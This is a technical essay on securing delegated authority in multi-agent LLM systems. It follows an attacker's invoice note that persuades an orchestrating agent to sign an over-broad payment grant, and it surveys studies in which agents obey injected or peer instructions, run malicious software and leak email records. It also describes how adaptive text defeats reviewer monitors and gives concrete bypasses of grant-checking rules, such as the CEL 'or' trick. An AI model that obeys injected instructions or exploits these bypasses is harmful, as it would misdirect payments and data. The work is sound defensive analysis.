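He also explains why a bad grant of this kind is hard to find later. Companies often let an assistant borrow a powerful shared account because this gets a demonstration working quickly. If the assistant then grants access, the grant looks legitimate because an administrator's account made it, and the log doesn't show who wanted it or whether anyone approved.

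### Whether the next agent would refuse

Alice's worker could in principle have protected her by refusing to pay the new account. But *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that sub-agents typically carry out an orchestrator's instructions without verifying them independently. An attacker who has influenced one agent therefore doesn't need access to the channel between agents, because that agent passes the attacker's instruction on in its normal messages.

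In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (July 2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to get 18 models to run malicious software. Seventeen ran it when the instruction came in a user's message, 15 when it was hidden in a document the agent retrieved, and all 18 when it came from another agent. The researchers concluded that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks from the 100 percent figure. A model counted as vulnerable if an attack succeeded even once in up to 18 trials, and most models were vulnerable by every route. Only Llama 4 refused the user but obeyed the peer. Three models, Llama 4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused the instructions in the document but obeyed the peer. In addition, the only job of the agent that received the peer's request was to execute instructions, and its prompt contained little guidance on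 security. The experiment does show that a worker built to follow instructions will probably follow bad ones, and many developers would build Alice's worker that way.

Some apparent trust in peers may be an effect of giving models tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared how five models handled 384 harmful requests in chat and with tools available. The models refused between 44 and 76 percent of the requests in chat, but all five often made an unsafe tool call for a request they had refused in words. Comparing a chatbot that refuses a user with an agent that obeys a peer would therefore mix the effect of having tools with the effect of trusting a peer. Tool access doesn't explain the results of Lupinacci and colleagues, whose models had tools in all three conditions.

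Agents can also be too obliging to people they don't work for. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners, and disclosed 124 email records. One tester succeeded partly by saying that time was running out. The agents refused only requests that looked obviously suspicious, such as one to transfer their configuration files.

### Letting ordinary code issue the grants

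The second premise is false if a language model never decides what a grant permits. For example, Alice's company could write a conventional program that issues every worker's grant for invoices and always limits payees to the supplier list. The attacker's note about new bank accounts could not then change the grant.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. A trusted program outside the model uses templates to turn the user's task into a first grant. Agents may propose further grants, but a second program rejects any that adds a destination, operation or type of data missing from the parent grant. In tests with planted instructions, two open models proposed the attacker's intended action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and the system blocked it every time.

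This works well when a company knows in advance what a task will involve, but the code needs to choose the terms as well as sign them. The harness that signed the worker's grant was also ordinary code, but it took the terms from the model. A template with a blank for the payee has the same weakness if the model fills it in. A fixed supplier list also prevents Alice's agents from paying a genuine new supplier until someone adds it, so there will be pressure to let the model make exceptions.

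Tran-Truong and colleagues say that their system does not infer what a user meant from free text or repair a policy that was already too broad. A resource server also can't tell from an ordinary signature whether a template or a model chose the terms. Bankr's code had once blocked Grok's replies, and nothing in those replies could have shown that the block was gone.

### Asking a second model to review

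A reviewer could make the first premise harder to satisfy, because the attacker would have to get past two models. Some results are encouraging. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) tested a check that uses a model's internal attention patterns to flag untrustworthy messages between agents. In a chain of agents answering questions, the check cut the success rate of one attack that manipulated these messages from 90.3 percent to 1.8 percent.

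The same experiment removed an agent from the system if more than 80 percent of its messages about the last 20 queries were flagged as violations. This rule removed every malicious agent in the tests and no innocent ones. But it would miss a persuaded issuer that signs one bad grant and 19 good ones, because the issuer's violation rate would be only 5 percent. An attacker who can adjust the text after each failure might also raise the success rate above 1.8 percent, as happened with most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked.

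A reviewer also needs the power to stop the grant. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harness, giving each orchestrating agent four sub-agents, one with a risky goal and three working for the user. When another sub-agent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrating agent still acted on the risky advice in 72.0 percent of cases on average (range 48 to 100 percent). In runs where it had to consult all four, a safer answer was available 84.0 percent of the time but decided the outcome only 25.0 percent of the time. Such overruled contradictions were rare, occurring in 760 of 27,826 runs, and a language model scored the runs. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a second opinion for protection when the orchestrating agent can ignore it.

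It is also hard to decide what the reviewer should read. If it reads the invoices, the attacker's note can influence it too. If it reads only Alice's request and the proposed grant, it is much harder to influence and could well object to "any payee", but it couldn't tell whether a supplier had really changed banks. The obvious solution is to have it consult a source that the attacker can't edit, such as the supplier list, but then ordinary code could do most of the checking.

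### Relying on a trusted organisation

A bank that has a contract with Alice's company may reasonably trust the company to be honest and careful with its keys. That is not enough reason to trust everything the company's agents sign, because those agents read invoices from strangers, and the bank's trust in the company does not extend to them. Surapani and colleagues therefore deny that an orchestrating agent is an inherently trusted decision-maker, and they distinguish holding a valid token from having enough delegated authority for a particular request.

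Reputation can even make matters worse between agents. When Mao and colleagues swapped the labels showing which sub-agents belonged to an orchestrating agent's own model family, the orchestrator became nearly three times as likely to obtain the risky response. Signed identities would prevent an attacker from faking such a label but would not help if the agent with the genuine label had been persuaded.

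If Alice's company has agreed in the contract to bear the loss from any grant its agents sign, the bank can sensibly accept the grant without knowing what Alice wanted. For a 480-euro invoice, knowing who pays for a mistake may be enough. The same arrangement would be a poor one for medical records, because compensation can't make a disclosed record private again.

### How a grant can be bad

The worker's grant in the running example is *too broad* because it lets the worker pay anyone. Hasbini distinguishes three ways delegated authority can grow: it can cover more actions, last longer, or pass to someone other than the intended party. A server can detect much of this growth by comparing each grant with its parent. But the worker's grant is no broader than its parent, the root grant, which also allows any payee. It is too broad only relative to Alice's task, and the payment server has no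 machine-checkable record of that task.

The same grant is also *misdescribed*. Its purpose line refers to "supplier invoices approved by Alice", but Alice never approved the altered invoice. The orchestrating agent wrote that line after reading the attacker's note. An attacker could also target the description itself, such as by persuading the agent to label a grant "read-only reconciliation" when it also permits payments.

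A grant can go to *the wrong holder*. Suppose the note had said that the supplier's own agent now collects payments, and had included that agent's public key. If the orchestrating agent names this key in the grant, the attacker can go directly to the payment server without having to influence the worker. Proof of possession does not prevent this, because the attacker controls the key that the grant names.

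Finally, a grant can be *within bounds but for the attacker's purpose*. Suppose the orchestrating agent, careful to grant as little as possible, permits the worker to make one payment of 480 euros to one account within the next ten minutes, and describes this accurately. The grant is narrower than any of the others and goes to the right worker, but the account belongs to the attacker. To detect this, the payment server would need the supplier's real account number.

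## What a grant says and what it permits

Alice also asked for a summary of the quarterly report. Suppose the orchestrating agent passes that job to a second worker after reading the attacker's note, and signs this grant:

| Part of the grant | Content | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Read-only access to the Q3 report" | Alice, an auditor or another agent's model |
| Files | Read anything under `/data/` | File server |
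| Payments | Up to 500 euros per invoice, any payee | Payment server |
| Lifetime | Thirty minutes | Both servers |

The label fits the job, but the agent has copied its own permissions into the fields below the label. The second worker could therefore read every invoice and pay the attacker 480 euros. Comparing this grant with the root grant would reveal nothing wrong, as with the first worker's grant.

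The label is a *description*, meaning text in a grant about the grant itself. The *effective permissions* are the actions the server allows a request to perform after applying every grant in the chain, Alice's own rights and its own policy. The signature covers both the label and the fields, so it shows that the same key signed them, but not that the label matches the fields.

### Who reads which part

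A person approving a grant will probably read the label and skip the fields. A language model can read both, but it treats both as text, so a misleading label can affect its conclusions. A server has to use the fields, because they are the only part that ordinary code can apply the same way every time.

Protocol designers often deliberately separate what a grant says from what it permits. The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025), a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools, added a `title` for people to read and kept `name` as the identifier for programs. The separation is convenient, but a tool's publisher could give `send_payment` the title "View balance".

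*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signed record for each delegation. A record can include an `operation_summary`, written for people, and a `delegated_policy`, which a server can evaluate. When the authorization server needs the user's approval, it shows her the summary, policy and scope. The signatures also cover the summary, but none of the draft's checks for resource servers compares it with the policy.

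In the draft's own example, one agent delegates "cart operations" to a second, which delegates "Check inventory for item 123" to a third. The first policy permits only requests whose action is `cart_op`, while the second permits only `inventory_check`. No request satisfies both, so the second policy isn't narrower than the first, and a server that compared them literally would refuse the chain. This is presumably a mistake in the example, but a reader could easily miss it because the summaries make the second grant sound narrower than the first.

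### Purposes, scopes and tool names

A purpose line limits a token's permissions only if the server has a rule for it. In Niyikiza's format, servers must ignore any top-level claim they don't recognise, so adding `purpose: read-only` to a token would leave its permissions unchanged. Niyikiza also omits the standard subject claim because any agent in the chain could set it to any value, and no cryptographic check would catch a false one.

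*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, leaves the meaning of scope names to each service and its documentation, so the names are less precise than they look. A scope called `reports:read` might cover only published reports on one server and unpublished drafts as well on another, because each server's code determines what the scope permits.

Combining scopes can also produce permissions nobody intended. Jones and colleagues treat a client's request for several scopes at several services as a request for every scope at every service. If an agent that wants to read files and send payments requests `read` and `send` for both the file server and the payment server, it has also asked for permission to send files, possibly to people outside the company.

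A tool can change while its name stays the same. Niyikiza notes that a tool identifier only names a capability. The Niyikiza draft of March 2026 advised including a version number or content hash in the identifier, as in `/tools/charge/v2`, so that all parties would mean the same tool. The June draft drops this advice from its rules for identifiers. That seems a loss, although a version number helps only if the publisher updates it whenever the tool's behaviour changes. A hash of the tool's list of arguments would reveal a new argument, but not a change to the code that handles the existing ones.

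### Missing and unknown limits

In Niyikiza's format, a grant lists tools and gives each one a map of limits on its arguments. An empty map, written `{}`, means the holder may call the tool with any arguments. Someone skimming the grant could easily take the empty braces to mean the opposite. An empty map also permits arguments that don't exist yet, so if the next version of `read_file` adds an `export_to` argument that sends the file to an outside address, the holder may use it.

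Once the issuer limits one argument, the default reverses, and the server must refuse any call that includes an argument missing from the map or leaves out one that is in it. To cap the amount of a payment but leave the payee open, the orchestrating agent must add an explicit wildcard for the payee. This is a good design because an auditor can see the wildcard and ask who wanted it.

Even a stated limit can permit more than intended. Niyikiza's `range` constraint makes the minimum and the maximum optional, so a payment limit with a maximum of 500 and no minimum also accepts an amount of −480. The payment server may treat that as an error or as a withdrawal from the payee, depending on its code.

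A server may also encounter a limit that it doesn't recognise. Suppose a grant restricts a worker to one folder using a constraint type called `path_containment`, and the file server's software is too old to support it. If the server skips the constraint, the worker can read files anywhere the server allows. Niyikiza therefore requires the server to refuse the request. As a result, even legitimate requests that use a new constraint type will fail until someone updates the server.

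The protection also depends on where the issuer puts the limit. Servers reject a request if they find an unknown constraint type, but they ignore unknown top-level claims and permission entries of other types. If an agent writes `read_only: true` at the top level, the claim describes the grant as read-only but doesn't restrict it, even if the agent meant it to.

Two servers can recognise the same limit and still apply it differently. Niyikiza's March draft illustrated `path_containment` with a rule that a cleaned path must begin with the permitted root. A server that applied this rule as a plain text comparison would let a worker restricted to `/data/invoices` read `/data/invoices-old`. The June draft instead requires the path to be the root or lie beneath it.

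### What a token exchange records

Token exchange is the standard OAuth method for trading one token for another. The client sends the authorization server a *subject token*, which identifies the user, and can add an *actor token*, which identifies the program that will act for the user. It can also specify the service and scopes the new token should cover. The authorization server applies its policy and returns a new token. In one example from Jones and colleagues, a service receives a token meant for itself and trades it for one that is valid for a minute at a backend service.

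The new token can contain an `act` claim, short for "actor". If the worker obtained its token for the payment server this way, the token might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "payment-server",
  "scope": "payments:send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "worker",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrating-agent" }
  }
}
```

Here `sub` identifies Alice, `aud` identifies the intended audience, the outer `act` identifies the program now acting for her, and the nested `act` identifies the program that acted before it. Jones and colleagues require a server to base its access decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor, so earlier actors are "informational only". An `act` claim contains only identities, so it can't record an expiry time or spending limit that an earlier agent set.

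It makes sense that a familiar name in the history shouldn't help a request, since the named agent may have been persuaded. But the rule also prevents a server from counting an earlier actor against a request. On a strict reading, the payment server should ignore the nested entry even if it knows that an attacker has taken over the orchestrating agent. For their own records, by contrast, Liu and colleagues require the server to treat the whole chain as invalid if anyone has revoked the identifier of any agent in it. They also describe nested `act` claims as a way for servers to trace earlier actors for authorization decisions, which contradicts the standard.

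Some exchanged tokens do not identify an agent. Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation, in which the token identifies both the user and the program acting for her, from impersonation, in which it identifies only the user. If the worker impersonated Alice, the payment server could not distinguish the worker's request from hers. A client that sends a subject token without an actor token can get only an impersonation token.

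### Narrowed or widened

A token's final scopes don't show how they were derived. Suppose the worker presents a token with the scopes `files:read` and `payments:send`. The root grant may have contained both, and the orchestrating agent may have passed them on. Or the orchestrating agent may have restricted the worker to `files:read`, and a badly configured authorization server may have restored `payments:send` when the worker exchanged its token. The scopes and the list of actors would be the same in both cases.

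Liu and colleagues identify a gap in the existing standards, which let the resource server see the final scope but not verify whether agents along the way narrowed or expanded it. Jones and colleagues mention that a new token might have a narrower scope than the old one, but they don't require this.

This may not matter much to a company with one well-run authorization server, which can compare the scopes itself before it issues each token. It matters more when a chain spans organisations. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), another draft, points out that without separately signed evidence from earlier steps, a server relies on the latest issuer to have preserved the list of actors faithfully. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard has no interoperable rules for preserving or validating the path. Some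 of the profiles it proposes reveal only part of the path, so a chain may include more actors than are listed.

Liu and colleagues propose putting a list of delegation records inside the token. Each record identifies the delegating agent, the receiving agent and the time of delegation, and the authorization server signs each record. The resource server checks that the records form an unbroken chain and that the scope never grows.

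However, the draft makes the scope in each record optional. Its minimal record contains the two identities, the time, the summary and the authorization server's signature. The scope then appears only in the token, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a resource server typically sees only the latest token. With minimal records, the resource server therefore can't compare scopes as the draft requires. Its only account of what each agent passed on is the signed free-text summary, which a language model may have written. To detect widening, a resource server should refuse any record without a scope. Niyikiza's format avoids the problem by giving the server every token in the chain, each with its own tools and limits.

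The delegating agent can also sign its record, and Liu and colleagues treat this signature as evidence that the agent consented. The signature helps if a compromised authorization server invents a delegation, but a persuaded issuer would sign too. The draft's list of adversaries includes malicious agents, thieves and a compromised authorization server, but not an honest agent that someone has misled.

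### Forwarding a token unchanged

An agent can avoid this record-keeping by handing its own token to the next agent. If the token works for anyone who holds it, the payment server will accept it from the worker. The server will treat the orchestrating agent as the current actor and log the payment under that agent's name. The worker gets all of the token's permissions, and there is no record of the delegation to check.

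Services can do the same thing. An MCP server, which offers tools under the Model Context Protocol, might receive a token from an agent and forward it to another service. An earlier version of the protocol's security guidance forbids servers from doing this without checking that the token was meant for them, a practice it calls "token passthrough". One reason for the ban is that the service receiving the forwarded token may rely on the token's audience for controls such as rate limits and monitoring.

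The current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), dated 28 July, requires clients to identify the target server when they request a token. It also requires servers to check that a token was issued for them before accepting it. A payment server that follows this rule will refuse a token meant for the file server. The check works only if the authorization server supports binding tokens to a specific server. WorkOS (2026), which sells authentication software, reports that developers still widely omit both the client's identification of the server and the server's check.

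The audience check doesn't detect forwarding between agents. If the orchestrating agent gives the worker a token for the payment server, the token has the right audience no matter who presents it. Proof of possession would stop the worker from using the token, unless the orchestrating agent also shared its private key or signed the worker's requests.

Some MCP servers don't use these tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), from the previous revision, made authorization optional and advised servers that communicate through standard input and output to take credentials from their environment instead. Such a server acts with whatever credentials it started with, much as Tymshare's compiler did. *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026), the security vendor Tigera's pre-release review of the July revision, notes that delegation and per-request authorization remain outside the specification.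 A server can therefore follow the specification and still have no delegation chain to check.

### What descriptions are good for

Alice can't reasonably approve a policy written in code, so she needs to see it in words. The safest way is to have ordinary code generate the words from the fields. For the second worker's grant, Alice would see something like "read all files under `/data/` and pay anyone up to 500 euros per invoice", which she might well question. An agent can add its own explanation, but the screen should show which text came from the agent.

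Descriptions also help after something has gone wrong. If a grant described as "read-only access to the Q3 report" permitted a payment, an investigator can start with the agent that signed it and what that agent had been reading.

A server can sometimes catch the mismatch before it pays. The simplest method is to use a short list of standard labels with a rule for each, such as refusing any "read-only" grant whose fields permit payments. Free text is harder to check against the fields because doing so probably requires another language model, which the text might also manipulate. But if that model can only reject grants, a successful attack on it has limited effects. The model might miss a mismatch, which leaves the server no worse off than without it, or reject a good grant, which would let an attacker delay Alice's payments but not redirect them.

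When the server finds a mismatch, it is usually better to refuse the whole grant than to allow the reading and refuse only the payments. The mismatch suggests that the agent was misled or made a mistake, so its choice to open every file under `/data/` may also be wrong.

A resource server may treat a grant's description as a reason to refuse a request, but never as a reason to allow one, even when the description matches the grant's fields. The agent that signed the grant wrote both the description and the fields, so an attacker who persuaded it to leave the payee open may also have persuaded it to write an accurate description, such as "pay supplier invoices to any account".

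Scope names follow this rule too. When a server finds `payments:send`, it looks up that exact string in a table its operator wrote, and the permission to make payments comes from the table. If an agent invents a reassuring scope such as `payments:safe`, the table has no entry for it and the server should allow nothing.

An operator can make a purpose enforceable in the same way. Suppose the payment server lets grants with the purpose code `supplier-invoice` pay only accounts on the company's supplier list. The code then limits the payment instead of just describing it, so the server rejects the attacker's new account. The operator must also prevent a persuaded agent from avoiding the rule by omitting the code or choosing another one.

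## Computing the permissions of a whole chain

After setting the labels aside, the payment server still has to consider the two grants the worker presents, and a longer chain could contain six. One grant may allow a payment that another forbids, so the server needs a rule for combining them.

### Grants as sets of calls

A call is a tool together with the values of its arguments, such as "pay 480 euros to account A". Each grant permits some calls and forbids the rest, so a server can treat a grant as the set of calls it permits. Niyikiza defines a token's authority this way. The definition also covers an expiry time if the time of the request counts as part of the call.

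Let P₀ be the set of calls that the root grant permits, P₁ the set for the next grant, and so on up to Pₙ, the set for the last grant in the chain. Let U be the calls that Alice may make herself at the time of the request, and S the calls that the server's own policy allows. The effective permissions are then:

E = P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ ∩ U ∩ S

The symbol ∩ stands for *intersection*, which keeps only the calls that belong to both sets. A call is in E only if every grant permits it, Alice could make it herself, and the server's policy allows it. The order of the grants doesn't affect E, and adding a grant can never add a call to it.

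U and S can change after the authorization server signs the root grant. If Alice leaves the accounts department and can no longer approve payments, U no longer contains any payments, so the worker isn't permitted to make any, even though neither grant has expired. Niyikiza's checking procedure uses only the chain, the trusted public keys, the call and the proof of possession, so that a server can run it without contacting anyone. It therefore doesn't check U or S. An operator who wants to apply Alice's current rights must first establish that the chain concerns Alice, because the format has no standard field for the user, and then look up her rights separately.

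The sets are usually too large to list, but the server can test the call it has received against each grant in turn, then against Alice's rights and its own policy. Because each call is tested separately, this method can't limit the total of several payments.

The *subset check* compares the grants with each other instead. The server refuses the chain unless each set lies within the one before it, written Pᵢ ⊆ Pᵢ₋₁ for every i from 1 to n. Attenuation here means issuing a grant whose set lies within its parent's. The server still has to apply U and S after this check.

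### When the two methods agree

If every grant in a chain passes the subset check, the intersection of all the grants is simply the last one. The proof is by induction on the length of the chain:

1. With only the root grant, the intersection is P₀, which is also the last set.
2. Suppose the claim holds for the grants up to Pₖ, so that their intersection is Pₖ. Adding the next grant gives Pₖ ∩ Pₖ₊₁. Since Pₖ₊₁ lies within Pₖ, every call in Pₖ₊₁ is in both, and the result is Pₖ₊₁.

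After a successful subset check, a server therefore needs to test the call against only the last grant. Niyikiza's procedure does this, and so does the one that *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes to another IETF group. This shortcut is safe only if the subset check is correct for every link.

A chain can fail the subset check even when the intersection of its grants equals the last grant. Suppose three grants limit payments to 500, 5,000 and 400 euros. Their intersection is the last grant, with its limit of 400 euros, but the chain fails the subset check because the second grant allows larger payments than the first.

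### A limit of 5,000 euros under a limit of 500

Suppose the attacker's note also claims that Alice's company owes 4,800 euros from last quarter. The orchestrating agent accepts the claim and writes a payment limit of 5,000 euros into the worker's grant, although the orchestrating agent's own limit is 500 euros. The table shows what happens to four requests from the worker, assuming Alice's rights and the server's policy allow them all. The first results column shows how a faulty server responds when it reads the last grant and skips the subset check.

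| Request | Last grant only | Intersection | Subset check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 4,800 euros to the attacker's account | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Pay 480 euros to the attacker's account | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Pay 480 euros to a genuine supplier | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Read an invoice | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

The faulty server pays out nearly ten times what the company authorized. Intersection caps every payment at 500 euros, which still lets the attacker get 480. The subset check stops the attacker completely, but it also delays payment to the genuine supplier.

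Both methods would have allowed the 480 euros in the original example, where the worker's grant stayed within the root grant.

### Whether to refuse the chain or cap the payment

When a language model may have written the grant, refusing the chain is usually the better response, as it is when a label doesn't match its grant. An agent has no good reason to issue a limit ten times its own, and whatever caused the 5,000 limit may also have affected the payee and the folder, which the intersection doesn't change. A capped payment of 480 euros would also look like any other payment, while a refusal gives the company a reason to check what the agent had been reading.

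*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) likewise has the verifier check every link and reject the whole chain if any link grants more permissions than its parent.

The main argument for capping is that refusals give an attacker a way to cause disruption. A single invoice with a persuasive number in it could block every payment that depends on the grant, and an over-eager agent could do the same by accident. This matters, but a delayed payment is normally easier to fix than a stolen one, and someone who can influence the agent this much could probably delay payments in other ways. But for a service that only returns public documents, capping the permissions and logging the discrepancy seems enough.

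Asor's proposal uses both operations. The issuer's software calculates the intersection of what the parent grant permits and what the agent requests, and signs the result. The server later runs the subset check. If the harness that signs for Alice's orchestrating agent worked this way, it would reduce the model's 5,000 to 500 before signing, and the worker could pay the genuine suppliers without delay.

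A drawback of the correction is that the server would receive an ordinary limit of 500, with no sign that the model's original request was higher. The harness should therefore record that request, and perhaps stop and prompt Alice when the difference is large. If the company's harness always narrows what it signs, a widened grant, such as a limit of 5,000, can reach the server only if the harness has failed or someone else is using its key. Either is a strong reason to refuse the chain.

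### SPKI, macaroons, Biscuit and UCAN

Servers were combining grants long before language models issued any. An early standard design is SPKI, the Simple Public Key Infrastructure, which *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) sets out. The server reduces each certificate to five fields: the issuer's key, the subject's key, whether the subject may delegate, the authorization and the validity period. It then merges neighbouring certificates:

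(K₀, K₁, yes, A₁, V₁) + (K₁, K₂, d, A₂, V₂) → (K₀, K₂, d, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂)

The server can merge two certificates only if the first certificate's subject, K₁, issued the second and had permission to delegate. Merging authorizations for up to 500 and up to 5,000 euros gives one for up to 500. The server keeps merging until one record is left, which links a key it already trusts to the key that made the request. Each issuer signs its certificate with its own private key, and the server verifies the signatures with the issuers' public keys.

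An SPKI authorization can describe a set of permissions compactly. *A Note On SPKI's Authorisation Syntax* gives an example that stands for four permissions by combining two departments, finance and personnel, with two operations on income records, reading and writing. Intersecting such descriptions takes more work than testing one call, because two grants that each list several alternatives may overlap in many combinations.

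Macaroons, which date from 2014, avoid calculating a combined description. A service makes a token with a secret key, and any holder can add a condition, called a caveat, by running it through a keyed hash function with the token's current signature as the key. The output replaces that signature in the token. A later holder can add more caveats but can't remove earlier ones, because that would require a signature it never received. The service recalculates the sequence of signatures from its secret key and tests the request against every caveat. Requiring every caveat to hold gives the intersection, so a caveat of "at most 5,000" placed after "at most 500" has no effect.

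Asor points out that every server that verifies a macaroon must hold the secret key that made it, so a compromised server could make new macaroons. Niyikiza adds that macaroons lack proof of possession.

Biscuit replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block of the token with its private key. The token also gives the holder a new private key for signing one more block, and the holder can pass on another new key with that block so that the next holder can add one too. Any server with the issuer's public key can verify the result. The blocks contain conditions written in a form of Datalog, a logic language, and the server runs a logic engine to check that the request meets the conditions in every block. The resulting permissions are again the intersection, though the server has to run a more complicated program to compute it.

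In UCAN, short for User-Controlled Authorization Networks, every participant has its own pair of keys. Whoever controls a resource signs the first delegation, and each recipient signs the next one with its own private key, so UCAN needs no central authorization server. The service that carries out the request verifies the chain with the public keys. In early versions, the service checked that each delegation granted no more than the one before it. Under the version 1.0 design, it instead checks the request's arguments against the conditions in every delegation, which moves UCAN from the subset check to the intersection.

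Niyikiza chose the opposite direction because a macaroon's conditions can take any form that the service knows how to evaluate, which means only the service can determine what they permit. If grants use a fixed vocabulary of limits, anyone who holds the chain can check that it narrows. Alice's worker could run the subset check when it receives its grant, before any call is made, and report the 5,000 immediately. This check requires limits that software can compare with one another.

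### Comparing two limits

Testing whether a payment of 480 euros is within a limit of 500 is easy. The subset check must instead establish that the parent grant permits every value that the child grant permits. A comparison rule that never wrongly accepts a child grant is called *sound*.

Niyikiza compares grants one argument at a time. This works because the limits on different arguments are independent, so the worker may combine any permitted payee with any permitted amount. If the child's payees and amounts each lie within the parent's, the parent permits every combination that the child permits. But independence also means that the built-in limits can't express a rule such as "up to 500 euros to listed suppliers and up to 50 to anyone else", where the maximum depends on the payee.

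The table gives the main rules, with a mistake that each should catch.

| Type of limit | A child is acceptable if | Example to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Its bounds are at least as tight as the parent's | The parent has a maximum of 500 and the child has none |
| Permitted values | Its list contains only values from the parent's list | The child adds a payee |
| Excluded values | Its list contains every value from the parent's list | The child drops a blocked payee |
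| Required items | It requires everything that the parent requires | The child drops a required item |
| Conditions joined by "and" | A separate condition, at least as strict, matches each of the parent's | The child drops a condition |
| Alternatives joined by "or" | Each alternative lies within one of the parent's | The child adds an alternative |

Exclusion lists are easy to get wrong because shortening one widens the grant, unlike shortening a list of permitted values. Suppose Alice's company has blocked two accounts after earlier frauds, and the root grant excludes both. The orchestrating agent then writes a grant for a worker that excludes only the first. A programmer might reuse the rule for permitted values here and accept the shorter list. The worker could then pay the second account, which the root grant forbids.

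Niyikiza generally requires the child to limit exactly the same arguments as the parent, because a server refuses any call with an argument that the grant doesn't mention. If the root grant limits the amount and doesn't mention the payee, a worker's grant that also limits the payee would permit only calls that the root grant refuses. The orchestrating agent can restrict payees later only if the company put an explicit wildcard for the payee in the root grant. However, if the parent places no limits on the tool, the child may add any limits.

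Asor instead requires a child to keep a limit on everything its parent limits, but lets it add limits on other things. This makes it easier for an agent to grant less than it has.

### Why a sound rule refuses harmless grants

For ranges and short lists, a server can compare two limits exactly. When limits are written in a richer language, checking whether one expression accepts everything that another does can take impractically long, and for a sufficiently powerful language no program can always give the right answer. A server that must reply promptly and never wrongly accept a child will then have to refuse some children that are narrower than their parents.

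Niyikiza's March draft did this deliberately for regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. It accepted a child expression only if it was identical to the parent's. A child that allowed the digits 0 to 4 under a parent that allowed 0 to 9 would fail, although it is narrower. The rule for negated limits was just as strict. If the parent allowed anything except a and b, the server had to refuse a child that excluded only a, since that would let b through, but it also had to refuse a child that excluded a, b and c, which is harmless. Niyikiza chose this rule because checking negations properly means running the comparison in reverse, which different programmers might implement differently.

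In both published versions, a server must refuse any pairing of limit types that the rules don't list, even when the pairing is harmless and checking it requires no difficult mathematics. If the root grant excludes two blocked accounts, the orchestrating agent can't restrict the worker to one genuine supplier, because the rules don't allow a single value under an exclusion list. They also don't allow a list of amounts such as 100 and 200 under a range of up to 500. A server could check both cases exactly by testing each value against the parent's limit, so these look like omissions that a later version could safely repair.

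Such refusals can also make a system less safe. An agent whose narrower grant keeps failing may copy its parent's limit, which always passes, and the worker then receives more than it needs. Niyikiza told issuers who need a tighter negation to request a new grant from the root issuer. This is sound, but it means agents can't issue those grants without contacting the authorization server.

### An "or" without brackets

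The March draft also allowed limits written in the Common Expression Language, or CEL, a small language for conditions. An agent could narrow a parent's condition by adding another after `&&`, which means "and". A simple server might therefore check only that the child begins with the parent's condition followed by `&&`. Niyikiza shows how to defeat that check. The parent's condition is `amount < 10000` and the child's is:

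`(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000`

The symbol `||` means "or", and CEL applies "and" first, just as arithmetic applies multiplication before addition. The child therefore accepts any amount below 10,000 or below 1,000,000, which raises the limit a hundredfold. To prevent this, Niyikiza required brackets around each added condition, so that an "or" inside them can't affect the parent's condition. Servers had to confirm this by counting brackets, without interpreting the expression.

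Bracket counting has a trap of its own, which the draft doesn't mention. Suppose the child reads:

`(amount < 10000) && ("(" != "") || (")" != "")`

The two comparisons test whether a bracket in quotation marks differs from an empty piece of text, which is always true. CEL treats the quoted brackets as text, which leaves an "or" outside any brackets, so it accepts every amount. But a program that also counts the quoted brackets would treat everything after `&&` as inside one matching pair and pass the child as a valid narrowing. A programmer who anticipates this can prevent it by making the program ignore brackets inside quotation marks.

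Checking the call against every link in the chain would stop both attacks. Evaluated separately, the parent's condition rejects a payment of 500,000 regardless of what the child's condition contains.

### A wildcard that stops at a slash

The March draft also contains a rule for file patterns that fails even when a server implements it correctly. An asterisk matches any characters except the slash between folder names, so the pattern `/data/*` covers the files directly inside `/data/` but not those in its subfolders.

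To compare two patterns that both end in an asterisk, the server looks at the text before it. If the child's text begins with the parent's text, the child counts as narrower. Niyikiza's own example is `/data/reports/*` under `/data/*`. The two patterns treat these files as follows:

| Grant | Pattern | `/data/q3.pdf` | `/data/reports/q3.pdf` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | `/data/*` | Permits | Denies |
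| Child | `/data/reports/*` | Denies | Permits |

The child permits a file that the parent denies, so its permissions are not a subset of the parent's. A server that follows the draft exactly will still accept the link and then check the call against only the last grant. The holder of a grant for the top folder could therefore give another agent access to any subfolder. The induction proof is still valid, but it assumes that every link narrows the permissions, and this link does not meet that assumption.

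The mistake probably comes from confusing two meanings of the asterisk. In a note on another example, Niyikiza describes `/data/*` as covering the full `/data` subtree, which would include the subfolders. If the asterisk matched slashes, the comparison rule would be correct. Alternatively, the asterisk could keep its stated meaning, and the rule could require that the text the child adds contain no slash. The rule would then accept `/data/q3-*` and refuse `/data/reports/*`.

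Niyikiza had described the comparison rule as sound and reported that an automated search with up to eight limits and eight values had found no counterexamples. But that search covered only the limits that work like lists, and the verification of patterns was still under way. The draft rightly advised programmers to be cautious about patterns.

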